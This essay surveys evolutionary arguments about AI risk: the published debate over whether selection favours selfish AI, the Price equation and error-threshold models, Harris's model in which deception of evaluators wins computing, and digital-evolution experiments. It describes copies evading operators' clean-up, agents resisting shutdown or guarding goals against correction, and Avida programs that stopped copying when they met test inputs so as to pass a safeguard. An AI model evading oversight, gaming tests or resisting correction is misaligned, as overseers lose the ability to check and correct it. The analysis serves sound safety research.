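Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS in April 2026. They share Hendrycks's concern, but make their firmest prediction about the ecosystem scenario, in which nobody chooses what to copy. They write that selfish replication there "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation". They base this on biology and decades of experiments with simple programs.

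The researchers do not think people can easily prevent this by suppressing unwanted copies. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports their warning that any imperfect control will select most strongly for traits that help copies escape it. Bacteria became resistant to antibiotics in this way. Suppose a million copies of a program are spreading and 10 of them can evade the operators' clean-up tool. Each sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and none of the evaders, and every surviving copy then makes one more. After three rounds, there are about 8 ordinary copies and 80 evaders.

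| Sweeps so far | Ordinary copies | Evaders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,990 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 20 | 20,020 |
| 2 | 400 | 40 | 440 |
| 3 | 8 | 80 | 88 |
| 4 | 0 | 160 | 160 |

The operators seem to be winning for the first three sweeps. After the seventeenth sweep, there are more than a million copies again, and the tool does not work on any of them.

The parallel is sound, but medicine also suggests that control can succeed without being perfect. Doctors treat tuberculosis and HIV with several drugs at once because microbes resistant to all of them are far rarer than microbes resistant to one. In the example, 1 copy in 100,000 evades the tool. If 1 in 100,000 also evades a second, unrelated tool, only 1 in 10 billion evades both, and a population of a million will probably contain none. This works only if evading one tool does not help with evading the other, and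 a program that could read its operators' plans might evade both.

Müller and colleagues also argue that evolving AI could be dangerous even if it had low intelligence. They cite the rabies virus, which has a genome of about 3 kilobytes and no understanding of mammals. It can still make an infected animal aggressive and fill its saliva with virus, so that the animal spreads it by biting. They therefore think the important threshold may be the complexity at which AI systems can evolve further complexity, which could come well before AI matches human thinking. They add that AI systems and people need some of the same resources, so an efficient self-replicator would sooner or later divert what people need to survive.

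Rabies shows that manipulation does not require intelligence, but the virus evolved that ability over a very long history of spreading among animals, which a new replicator would lack. Language models have a different advantage, since they learn from human writing how people persuade one another.

Above all, Müller and colleagues want the reproduction of AI systems to remain under central human control, which their institute says must be "absolute and complete". Complete control is already impossible for open-weight models, because nobody can recall every downloaded copy. In their abstract, they also propose gating replication, treating model variants as genetic material, and changing selection pressures so that deception brings no advantage. Changing the pressures seems more practical than complete control, since it could help even if some copying is unsupervised.

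### Breeding for docility

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI systems undergo selection in Lewontin's broad sense, which includes breeding by people. He then predicts selfishness, which biologists have good reason to expect from blind selection. In an appendix, Hendrycks says he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that the difference does not affect whether a population evolves, but they argue that it greatly affects what the population becomes.

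Boudry and Friederich's main example is dogs. People have bred many kinds of dog to be meek and obedient, and killed aggressive individuals or kept them from breeding. So dogs evolved by natural selection in Lewontin's sense while becoming less selfish. Boudry and Friederich expect AI developers to weed out systems that appear selfish or deceitful, which would put those traits at a disadvantage.

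They think domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. They also agree with Hendrycks that systems that copy themselves without supervision and compete for computing time and money would be a grave danger.

The objection succeeds against Hendrycks's argument as he states it. Competition between companies does not guarantee selfish systems, since the companies may be competing to sell obedient ones. But the objection leaves open whether developers can recognise the traits they want to breed out. An AI system that understands how people choose between systems could hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would have to be selfish already, so the argument would assume the selfishness it is meant to explain. They add that deception would count as Darwinian only if it built up over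 many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it.

The charge of circularity is too strong, because selection can produce a disguise without any selfish motive. Barnyard grass is a weed of rice fields. Farmers who weeded by hand pulled up the plants that looked least like rice, and over many generations the young grass came to look very like rice, though the farmers didn't want this and plants have no motives. However, barnyard grass sows its own seed, so the farmers controlled only which plants died. The closest parallel in AI would be an open-weight model that strangers keep copying after its developer has withdrawn it. A developer that alone decides what to copy has more control than those farmers did, but it too can reject only what it notices.

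### Many breeders

Müller and colleagues replied to Boudry and Friederich in their PNAS paper. Boudry answered in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and condensed his answer into a letter to the journal, *Domesticated, not feral*. The journal published a reply from Müller and colleagues in July 2026, and Boudry responded once more in *What Does AI Want?*

Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich mostly assume central control over copying. They say the spread of open-weight models looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology", because many users, hobbyists and competitors decide what gets copied. A company may select for docility, but platforms that use its models may select for engagement or the ability to get past filters, and attackers may select for offensive ability.

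Boudry replies that selection by many people still counts as breeding, even without a central programme. Thousands of people with different preferences produced medieval crops and dog breeds this way. Varied preferences should make it less likely that AI systems all converge on one selfish type. If a company breeds an AI system to be addictive, the harm comes from the company's pursuit of profit, as it does with cigarettes.

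Selection of AI systems by people is not blind, but people whose preferences differ in most respects can still favor the same trait. Nearly everyone who buys an AI agent wants it to finish its task despite obstacles, and an agent with too much of that trait could treat shutdown as another obstacle. A bad model is also harder to withdraw when many people breed their own versions. A company can stop running a model that only it controls, but nobody can make thousands of hobbyists stop running theirs.

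### Selecting for intelligence

Breeding animals for milk or wool had little effect on how easily people could control them. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues think this will close the gap in ability that lets people stay in control. Their institute goes further and says that thousands of years of breeding made animals easier to control, while selecting AI systems for intelligence will make them better at deceiving people and more likely to do so.

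That claim combines ability with inclination. Boudry argues that greater ability does not bring a desire to dominate. For decades, people have selected chess programs for strength, and programs far stronger than any grandmaster are no harder to control than weak ones. He says a drive for dominance has to come from either programmers or thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs are weak evidence about agents because, as Boudry and Friederich themselves note, a chess program has no conception of what it is, how people trained it or how it affects the world. They report that developers are widely expected to have strong incentives to build systems with this understanding, because such systems will be much more powerful. Chess programs show that skill at one task can grow without an inclination to escape, but they are weaker evidence about systems that know they can be switched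 off. Boudry's list of possible sources of self-serving drives also leaves out the planning that Omohundro described.

### Judging by behaviour

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. They add that usefulness trades off against controllability, so developers will feel pressure to give up some control.

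Boudry replies that breeders judged animals in this way for millennia without knowing anything about genes, though he grants that it is "not without risk". The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a badly bred dog could harm only the people near it, while one AI model may serve millions. If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At a million uses a day, that would be about 300 failures daily. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure, and even those would be weak evidence if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

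Deception makes such tests less reliable. Müller and colleagues say AI systems are already competent at it. Boudry thinks models only appear to deceive, because they learn from human writing and continue a story as a person might. He argues that deception in biology helps the deceiver survive or reproduce, but a deployed language model has no such stake. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who says that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on whole systems under pressure to survive.

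Müller and colleagues answer that deception, whatever its origin, gives an AI system leverage over people, which the system could use to gain the ability to replicate. This is a good reason to worry about deception, but it is not evidence that selection has already produced a self-serving drive. Boudry also goes too far in saying that a model's future spread does not depend at all on deceiving anyone. If developers build on the version that raters like best, answers that mislead raters can affect which version has successors. Rana and Singh add that deception matters more if deceptive variants can persist, recombine and face selection across deployments.

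### How near the danger is

The two sides agree most on what to avoid. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks notes that Müller and colleagues think breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely, though the chance of escape always remains.

They disagree about how soon such an escape might happen. Müller and colleagues argue that some techniques are moving towards the ecosystem scenario. They cite the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites coding agents and the better versions become parents of further versions. Boudry rightly points out that people control selection there, because they chose the coding tests that determine which agents have offspring. In their reply, Müller and colleagues rely instead on tests in which AI systems copied themselves, but these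 tests show the ability to replicate, not who controls selection.

Müller and colleagues also asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while AI systems have always been under human control. Müller and colleagues said he had misread them. They meant that, before the pandemic, people knew the routes by which new animal diseases arise and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes.

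Because the danger is uncertain, Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry answers that caution can also do harm, and blames it for avoidable deaths from air pollution where countries rejected nuclear power. He is more open to a narrower principle for risks that are catastrophic and irreversible. The case for banning the release of self-replicating agents does not depend on settling this dispute, because a ban would give up few benefits. Complete central control over the copying of AI models would mean giving up much more.

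Boudry also expects less harm if AI systems do escape. He argues that defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades and that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Viruses also often become less lethal. But a species can survive a virus and still suffer enormous losses, as rabbits did after Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control them. The first strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains then took over because their hosts lived longer and spread them for longer.

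### Cowen's request for a model

In April 2023, soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why it contained no formal model. In the Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he pointed out that evolutionary biology and economics have many such models. He wondered how Hendrycks could put the probability of doom above 80% without one.

Cowen wanted a model to include the fact that people copy and recommend AI systems that please them, at least in the early days, so AI systems should evolve to please. He also wanted it to include principal-agent contracts, which tie someone's reward to results when an employer cannot watch the work. Such contracts might get the best possible work out of AI systems that do not mind risk. Systems that do mind it will do too little, and people may stop investing in systems that do nothing.

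The point about pleasing people is stronger than the one about contracts. Contracts work only on a system that values the reward and can't just take it, and Hendrycks is worried about systems that could take it. Harris's theory of self-designing AI is one later attempt to formalize the selection argument.

Even a very simple model helps to locate the disagreement. Let h be the share of all copying that people decide, with the rest happening without anyone's choice. Suppose that where people decide, a self-serving variant leaves 0.8 successors for each one that a docile variant leaves, because people dislike it. Where nobody decides, it leaves 1.5. Its average fitness relative to the docile variant is

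0.8 × h + 1.5 × (1 − h)

With these invented numbers, the self-serving variant spreads when h is below about 71%. Its relative fitness is 0.87 if people decide 90% of copying, so it declines, and 1.15 if they decide half, so it takes over. Hendrycks, Müller and colleagues, and Boudry and Friederich all accept that AI systems can evolve and that selection without human control would favour self-serving traits. Much of their disagreement is about whether h will stay high. Hendrycks expects competition to push it down, and Boudry thinks it is still close to 100%.

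The other disputed number is the 0.8, which assumes that people recognise the self-serving variant and dislike it. If the variant is good at appearing useful, people might slightly prefer it, and the figure could be 1.05. The variant would then spread at any value of h. Even at 100%, where people choose every copy, it would make up most of the population within 150 generations, like the rare variant with a 5% advantage in the earlier table.

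## Mathematical models of evolving AI systems

The calculations so far compared fixed types, such as a docile variant and a self-serving one, and assumed that every copy was identical to its parent. But AI systems often change between versions. The Price equation, which the American scientist George Price derived around 1970, covers both these changes and selection.

### The Price equation

Take any trait that someone can measure as a number, such as how often an agent asks for extra computing time, and call its value z. Let w be an individual's relative fitness, meaning the number of successors it leaves divided by the population's average, so that w averages 1. Let Δz be the amount by which an individual's successors differ from it, on average. The change in the population's average, as Gardner (2020) writes it in *Price's equation made clear*, is

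change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

E means the average over all parents. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more successors. The equation follows from the trait's average among the successors, which is E(w × (z + Δz)) because a parent with twice as many successors counts twice. Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w × Δz), and since w averages 1, E(wz) − E(z) is the covariance.

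Cov(w, z) is the selection term and E(w × Δz) is the transmission term. In the earlier example of agents asking for extra computing time, half the agents asked on 10% of tasks and left two successors each. The other half asked on 30% and left three each, so the relative fitnesses are 0.8 and 1.2. The covariance is the average of (−0.2) × (−10) and 0.2 × 10, which is 2 percentage points. The transmission term is 5 percentage points, because the developer's update added 5 points to every successor.

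The equation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing by itself. Gardner reports that critics have compared it to the footballers' joke that a team wins by scoring more goals than the other side. He replies that a child learning the game needs to know this, and that the equation likewise gives a general definition of selection.

For AI, it is probably most useful as a warning against inferring selection from a trend. If customers' choices raise models' average tendency to work around shutdown requests by 2 points per generation, and safety training between versions lowers it by 3, the tendency falls even though selection favours it. It would start to rise if developers dropped the training.

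### When average fitness rises

The trait can be fitness itself. If f is the number of successors an individual leaves, Harris shows that the equation becomes

change in mean f = (variance of f ÷ mean f) + average change in f during copying

The last average gives more weight to parents with more successors. A variance can't be negative, so if every successor inherits its parent's fitness unchanged, mean fitness can only rise or stay level. This is a version of the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the statistician Ronald Fisher named in 1930. In the example above, the mean is 2.5 successors and the variance is 0.25, so the mean rises by 0.25 ÷ 2.5 = 0.1 in one generation. It keeps rising towards 3, the highest fitness in the original population, and can't exceed it.

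Mean fitness can fall despite selection if copying damages the agents. Suppose selection alone would raise the mean from 2.5 successors per agent to 2.6. If every agent in the next generation leaves 0.2 fewer successors than its parent did, the mean falls to 2.4 instead. Mean fitness can also fall because the environment gets worse, for instance when a million agents compete for processors that a thousand used to share. *The Price Equation Program* therefore treats Fisher's result as describing only the part of the change in fitness that natural selection causes and inheritance passes on.

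Random errors in DNA do more harm than good on average, but engineers' redesigns can be large and are meant as improvements. The transmission term in AI could therefore outweigh selection, whether that term is positive or negative, which makes Fisher's theorem a poor guide to AI development.

### How accurate copying has to be

Selection can't keep a useful design if copying ruins it faster than selection spreads it. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit for molecules that copy themselves. In the simplest case, one sequence of L symbols leaves σ times as many copies as any other sequence, and each symbol has a chance u of coming out wrong. A copy is perfect with probability (1 − u)^L, so the sequence persists if

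σ(1 − u)^L > 1

For small u, this means u × L must be less than the natural logarithm of σ. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* (Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry, 2014) gives a limit of about 100 letters for an error rate of 1%. This makes the origin of life harder to explain, because early replicators needed more complex machinery to copy themselves more accurately, but that machinery required a longer sequence, which they couldn't maintain until they copied more accurately (Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg, 2005, *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*).

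A 54-gigabyte model has 432 billion bits. If it leaves 10% more successors than its rivals, σ is 1.1. Dividing the natural logarithm of 1.1, about 0.095, by 432 billion gives 2.2 × 10⁻¹³. The model therefore persists in the population only if fewer than about 2 bits in 10 trillion flip per copy, which means that at least about 91% of copies must have no errors. Ordinary file transfers, with their automatic checks, meet this standard.

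The formula also overstates the harm, because it counts any flipped bit as the loss of the whole advantage. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight changes that weight by less than 1%, which would hardly affect a model with 27 billion weights. A few bits matter far more, such as the leading bit of the exponent. Flipping that bit can multiply a weight by more than a trillion, which may wreck the model's output.

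Takeuchi and colleagues correct Eigen's formula for harmless changes. If a fraction λ of single changes do no harm, the effective error rate is roughly u × (1 − λ). If, for illustration, 999 flips in 1,000 were harmless, the model could tolerate about 2 errors in 10 billion bits, a thousand times as many as without the correction. They tested the correction by simulating a 76-letter RNA whose folded shape gave it a tenfold advantage. About 40% of single changes left the shape intact, and the shape persisted up to an error rate of between 4.5% and 4.8%, compared with the 3% limit given by Eigen's formula. The allowance for harmless changes would be much larger for prompts, because an agent that paraphrases the instructions it passes on may change most of the letters without changing the meaning.

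A population that crosses the error threshold doesn't necessarily die out. Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, compare a fitter type that leaves 3 offspring with a hardier type that leaves 2 but has half the error rate. When errors alter half of the fitter type's offspring and a quarter of the hardier type's, each leaves 1.5 true copies of itself. If error rates rise further, the hardier type takes over. The population dies out only if errors spoil more than half of the hardier type's offspring.

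Biologists use "survival of the flattest" to describe cases where a type on a low, broad hill of the fitness landscape beats one on a tall, narrow peak. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, knew of no experiment that clearly showed the effect in RNA viruses, but Harris cites a 2007 virus experiment that supports it. Wilke also argues that there is no error threshold if some errors are fatal, but *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants* disputes this. Survival of the flattest could matter for agents that rewrite themselves, since a high-performing design that breaks when edited may lose to a weaker one that tolerates edits.

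### Exact copies and guarded goals

Copying can also be too accurate for evolution. Gardner rewrites the selection term as the slope of fitness against the trait, multiplied by the trait's variance. If all the copies are identical, the variance is zero, so the selection term is also zero, however much the trait would affect spreading if it varied.

An AI system might keep its copies identical on purpose. Omohundro argued that capable planners would have reason to stay in operation, and he also expected them to protect their goals from change. A planner whose goal is to win chess games has a reason to ensure that its copies share that goal, because a copy with a different goal would work toward something else. The planner could largely ensure this by copying its weights exactly and checking the copied file. A population descended from one such system could grow without evolving and would keep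 the founder's drives.

Selection would still act between lineages even if AI systems protected their goals from change. If ten systems with different goals each copy themselves exactly, the goal of the fastest copier will become the most common. The process ends with that system's lineage dominant, as Fisher's theorem describes, and can't produce a goal that none of the original ten had. Whether this outcome is good depends on the original systems' goals, and a system that protects a bad goal is harder to correct than one whose goal drifts.

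Variation would return through retraining, which may change behaviour unintentionally, and through edited prompts and inherited notes. *Studying Language Change Using Price Equation and Pólya-urn Dynamics* notes that the Price equation applies to learning and culture as well as to genes, so it covers this kind of inheritance too. If a system protected only its weights, its successors could therefore still behave differently.

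Redesign is probably the hardest source of variation to guard against. To produce a more capable successor, a system has to carry its goals over into a design that works differently, and it may fail. But a system that refuses the risk could fall behind. Suppose an exact copier always leaves 1.10 successors per generation, while a lineage that redesigns itself starts at 1.00 and improves by 1% each generation. From equal starting numbers, the redesigners match the copier's fitness after ten generations and outnumber its descendants after 21. With these invented numbers, competition works against systems that avoid redesign to protect their goals, for as long as redesign keeps increasing fitness.

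### Why many new lineages die out

Averages describe large populations well, but a new lineage starts with one copy or a few, so chance matters a great deal. Mathematicians model such a lineage as a branching process, in which each copy independently leaves a random number of successors, with mean R. If R is below 1, the expected number of copies shrinks every generation and the lineage eventually ends. If R is exactly 1, the lineage also eventually ends, unless every copy always leaves exactly one successor, because the number of copies fluctuates randomly and can't recover from zero.

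An R above 1 makes survival possible but not certain. Let s be the chance that a line founded by one copy lasts indefinitely. The line ends only if the lines of all the founder's successors end. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution, this gives

s = 1 − e^(−R × s)

The equation has no simple solution for s, but a computer can solve it numerically.

| R | Chance that one founder's line lasts | Chance that at least one line lasts, with ten founders |
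|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 86% |
| 1.5 | 58% | over 99.9% |
| 2.0 | 80% | over 99.9% |

A single escaped copy with an R of 1.1 would therefore probably leave no lasting line, but someone who released ten copies would probably start one. R counts only working successors, so failed copies lower it. If each copy of a program makes 1.3 successors on average and a quarter of them don't work, R is 0.975 and the line will die out. Bull and colleagues similarly multiply the number of offspring by the fraction without mutations.

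A line with an R below 1 will die out if it doesn't change, but it may last long enough to evolve. With an R of 0.9, a founder's line contains ten copies on average, including the founder. If 1 new copy in 1,000 is a variant with an R of 2, about 0.7% of founders would give rise to a variant whose line lasts, so a thousand separate releases would very likely produce at least one. Exact copying offers some protection because it produces no variants, so a line with an R below 1 dies out.

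Real copies would not be fully independent. An operator who finds one may search for the rest and delete them all at once, and R will fall as the lineage runs out of suitable machines. Tests of how often a current model succeeds in copying itself therefore measure only one of the factors that determine R.

### Harris's model of self-designing AI

Harris models AI systems that design their own successors, which may have little in common with their parents. He represents each system as a program, a string of binary digits. A terabyte of memory could hold any one of about 10 to the power of 2.4 trillion different programs, nearly all of which would crash or do nothing useful. The designs form a tree that starts from one program and branches in each generation, and no branch ever leads back to an earlier design.

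In the model, each program suggests successors with fixed probabilities. People control only the program's fitness, which is the amount of computing its successors receive. In every generation, the model multiplies each program's abundance by its fitness and divides the result among the successors it suggests.

Long-run success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants together multiply each generation. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. Starting from one unit each, A's lineage grows to 3 units and stays there. B's lineage is still 1 unit after the first generation, then grows to 2, 4 and 8, passing A's in the third generation. A's lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2, even though A itself has the higher fitness.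 The average is a geometric mean, so a lineage whose mean fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an exponent of 2, not the arithmetic mean of 2.5.

A program's exponent is never higher than its ancestor's, because all of the program's descendants are also the ancestor's. Harris gives an example in which the first program has a fitness of 1 and two possible successors, with fitnesses of 1.5 and 0.5. Every later program also has one fitter and one less fit successor, and the steps halve in size each generation. The line that always steps up approaches a fitness of 2, while a line whose first step is down never exceeds 1. In the long run, any branch that has ever taken a step down shrinks to a negligible share of the population.

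Fitness does not necessarily increase in these models. In the simplest tree, each program suggests only one successor, and each successor can be less fit than the last. Mean fitness may then fall towards zero, and selection can't prevent this because there is never more than one kind of program to choose from. Harris admits that it seems odd for an AI system to design successors less intelligent than itself, but notes that a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards a better design.

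He proves that mean fitness approaches the best reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance, η (eta), of suggesting a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and only ever copies itself. Suppose η is 10% and the best reachable fitness is 2. In each generation, at least a tenth of the unlocked programs' successors are locked, so the unlocked programs as a group can multiply by at most 1.8. Locked copies of the best programs multiply by nearly 2, so they eventually make up almost the whole population.

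This works only if locking is permanent. Harris also considers a weaker condition, in which each program has a chance η of suggesting some successor at least as fit as itself. This guarantees only that the long-run geometric mean of fitness is at least η times the best reachable value, which is a tenth of that value in the example. The mean fitness can keep rising and falling forever.

The locking result also bears on guarded goals. Programs that copy themselves exactly fall behind as long as redesign keeps raising fitness, but they eventually win if fitness has a ceiling, because programs near it have little to gain from changing. Without a ceiling, a new design can always overtake every locked one. Harris shows that useless successors could then repeatedly make up nearly 90% of the population, even with an η of 10%. The theorem is about fitness alone, so the locked-in goals would be those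 of whichever programs received the most computing, whether or not anyone intended them.

The locking result assumes that a locked copy keeps its fitness forever. This seems unrealistic for commercial AI, where even the best model loses customers as better ones appear.

### Deception as a route to more computing

Harris then supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real ability and one from deceiving its evaluators. He assumes that successors inherit the two independently. Under the locking conditions, selection pushes both to their highest reachable values. If evaluators give up to 10 units of computing for ability and deception can win up to 3 more, the total reaches 13 only when both are at their maximum. A deceptive program then leaves 30% more successors than an honest one of equal ability. If 1 program in 1,000 were deceptive at the start, deceptive programs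 would outnumber honest ones after 27 generations.

A confident tone counts as deception here if it gets a program more computing without improving its work. The result depends on evaluators rewarding deception, however, and whether they do is an empirical question. If evaluators catch most deception and punish it, deception could reduce fitness, and selection would work against it, as Boudry and Friederich expect when developers breed for docility. Ability and deception might also compete for the same resources, in which case selection would favour whatever mixture got the most computing.

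Harris also warns that high fitness does not ensure that programs are useful. If usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness, the population's expected usefulness settles at the level typical of the fittest programs, which may be well below the best possible. This result no longer holds if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, because a rare failure could outweigh all the good the other programs do.

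As a remedy, he proposes capping fitness and basing it on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. He accepts that systems could still exploit flaws in the task, but they would gain nothing by deceiving a human evaluator. Capping the computing that any design's successors receive seems practical. Objective criteria are harder to apply to the qualities that matter most for safety, since nobody has an automatic test of whether a system gives honest advice. Without any human judgement, the breeder also could not reject a system that scores well but behaves badly.

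The remedy works only if people keep control of the hardware. Harris's theorems hold regardless of what determines fitness, so they could also describe copies that take computing power without permission. But in that case, nobody could choose the fitness criteria.

Harris describes the model as an extremely simplified first attempt. His programs don't communicate, form coalitions or adjust their designs in response to rivals or to people's behaviour. The tree rules out merging programs or reusing parts of earlier ones, though AI developers do both all the time. The theorems describe the very long run and don't estimate how many generations it takes to get there. They also treat the population as a continuous quantity, so a superior design can survive as a tiny share of the population until it grows. In a real population it would begin as a single copy, and by the branching calculation, the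 line of a copy with an R of 1.1 would die out about four times in five.

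## Evolution experiments with simple programs

Mathematical models show what follows from assumed fitnesses. Since around 1990, researchers have also run closed simulations in which short programs copy themselves and nobody picks the survivors. Müller and colleagues rely partly on such experiments to argue that undirected selection leads to parasitism and deception.

### Tierra

The best-known of these experiments took place on a simulated computer called Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) describes starting each run with one hand-written program, the ancestor, which had 80 instructions in a memory with room for 60,000. The ancestor only copies itself. It finds its beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a free block of that size and copies its instructions there one by one. The copy then starts running as a separate program.

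The programs compete for memory and processor time. Tierra gives each program short turns on the processor. Once the memory is 80% full, it deletes programs to make room, roughly oldest first, though programs whose instructions cause errors tend to be deleted sooner. Each program can write only in its own memory, but it can read and run the code of any other. Variation comes from random bit flips, which happen about once for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied and also at random places in the memory.

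Copying the ancestor takes a little over 800 steps, and the memory soon holds about 375 programs. If each copies itself once before deletion, as most did early in a run, a generation lasts about 300,000 steps. Parasites typically appeared within the first few million steps, or roughly ten generations.

Ray traced one parasite to a single flipped bit. The ancestor finds its copying routine by searching nearby memory for a pattern that marks where the routine starts. The flipped bit turned that marker into the one for the end of the program, so the mutant measured itself as 45 instructions long and made offspring that lacked the copying routine. These offspring can reproduce only near an ordinary program, whose copying routine they find by the same search and run. The ordinary program loses nothing directly, but the parasite multiplies faster because it has only 45 instructions to copy.

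When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach and died, and the hosts recovered. The two populations rose and fell in cycles, like those of predators and prey. Later mutations produced hosts that resisted parasites, parasites that got round this resistance, and programs that exploited the parasites.

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Runs its own copying routine |
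| Parasite | 45 | Runs a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, while the 45-instruction parasite dies out around it |
| Second parasite | 51 | Persists alongside the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Copies itself, and also takes over the processors of parasites |
| Social program | 61 | Copies itself only when similar programs are next to it |
| Cheater | 27 | Sits between social programs and captures their processors |

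When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine loads the hyper-parasite's address and length into the parasite's processor, which copies the hyper-parasite from then on. This drove the parasites extinct and left a population of close relatives. Ray thinks this relatedness allowed the social programs to evolve, which fits Hamilton's rule. Cheaters then invaded the social programs.

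Ray told Messenger, a University of Delaware publication, that he had no idea all these types would appear, but his rules made them possible. A parasite needs neighbours whose code it can run, and short programs do best when every program gets equally long turns on the processor. The smallest program that evolved had 22 instructions and copied itself almost six times as fast as the ancestor. When Ray changed the rules to favour long programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. Tierra shows that unsupervised copying can produce exploitation, but the form it takes depends on which traits the surroundings favour.

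Boudry says that a drive for dominance has to come from programmers or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Parasites in Tierra took far fewer generations to evolve because one flipped bit was enough, but a drive to control people would presumably require many changes that work together. Tierra does support his claim that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. Ray started one population with 20 sizes of host, and only 8 were left after 30 million steps. When he added a parasite to the same mixture, 15 sizes remained after 35 million steps.

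Ray cites the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices which evolve their own standards of success would not be useful for human purposes, because those standards might diverge from ours. A small divergence of this kind occurred in Tierra, when selection produced descendants of Ray's self-reproducing program that could not reproduce on their own.

### Complex functions and robust copiers

Avida, a later system, also starts from a hand-written program that copies itself, but it rewards programs that carry out certain calculations with more processor time, so they copy themselves sooner. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a study in which Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida to test how complex functions evolve. The hardest function was determining whether two 32-bit numbers were equal. About half the populations evolved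 it, each in a different way, using between 17 and 43 instructions.

Some lineages got there through mutations that made them worse at reproducing, and in two cases a mutation halved the program's fitness. Harris suggested that a temporary loss of fitness might be a necessary step towards a better design. These lineages are examples of that, and they show that a harmful change can last long enough for a later mutation to make it valuable.

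Selection also doesn't always favour the fastest copier. Two of Ray's populations died out after their programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions while the mutation rate stayed the same, which probably took them past the error threshold. In *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), Claus Wilke, Charles Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study the effects of high mutation rates. They derived forty pairs of populations from forty ancestors and gave one population in each pair four times the mutation rate of the other.

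The experiment confirmed that survival of the flattest, in which a hardier type beats a faster copier, happens in real populations of programs. Wilke and Adami (2003) add that a population can raise its average fitness while its members copy themselves more slowly. Selection favours whatever leaves the most working descendants, so it will not always produce a tendency to copy as fast as possible.

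### Programs that behaved differently under test

Lehman and colleagues also collected an account of a safeguard that failed. Ofria was studying how Avida's programs adapt to high mutation rates. Faster copying and greater robustness both help a program spread, and he wanted to see the effect of robustness alone, so he tried to block every mutation that made a program copy itself faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster there than its parent did, the system deleted it; otherwise, it stayed in the population.

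Copying rates stopped rising at first, as expected, but then began to climb again. Ofria eventually found that every test used the same input numbers, while inputs in the main population varied. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's numbers, so they passed. In the main population, they did the calculations that earned extra processor time and copied themselves faster than their parents had.

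Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main population. This helped, but copying rates still rose because programs evolved to use the random inputs to do the rewarded calculations only some of the time. A program that did them half the time had an even chance of looking slow during the test, and if it passed, it could copy itself faster in the main population. Ofria finally stopped the rise by tracking copying rates along each lineage and deleting any running program that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors.

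Lehman and colleagues compare the programs to animals that play dead in front of a predator, though the programs had no concept of a test or of Ofria and needed no wish to deceive him. Suppose 1,000 mutants can copy themselves faster than their parents. Of these, 999 copy faster whatever the input, while one happens to contain a condition that stops it copying when it receives a particular number. If the test uses that number, it deletes the 999 and keeps the one, whose descendants inherit the condition. The mutation that created the condition was as random as any other. Hand-weeding made barnyard grass look like rice through the same kind of selection.

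The programs that behaved randomly have a similar explanation. A program that always did the rewarded calculations would always fail the test, and one that never did them would gain nothing, so the programs that spread did them only some of the time.

This experimental result directly supports Müller and colleagues' warning that imperfect control selects for traits that evade it. But Ofria regained control once he measured what programs actually did over generations. He could observe and delete every program in his population, which no developer can do with downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

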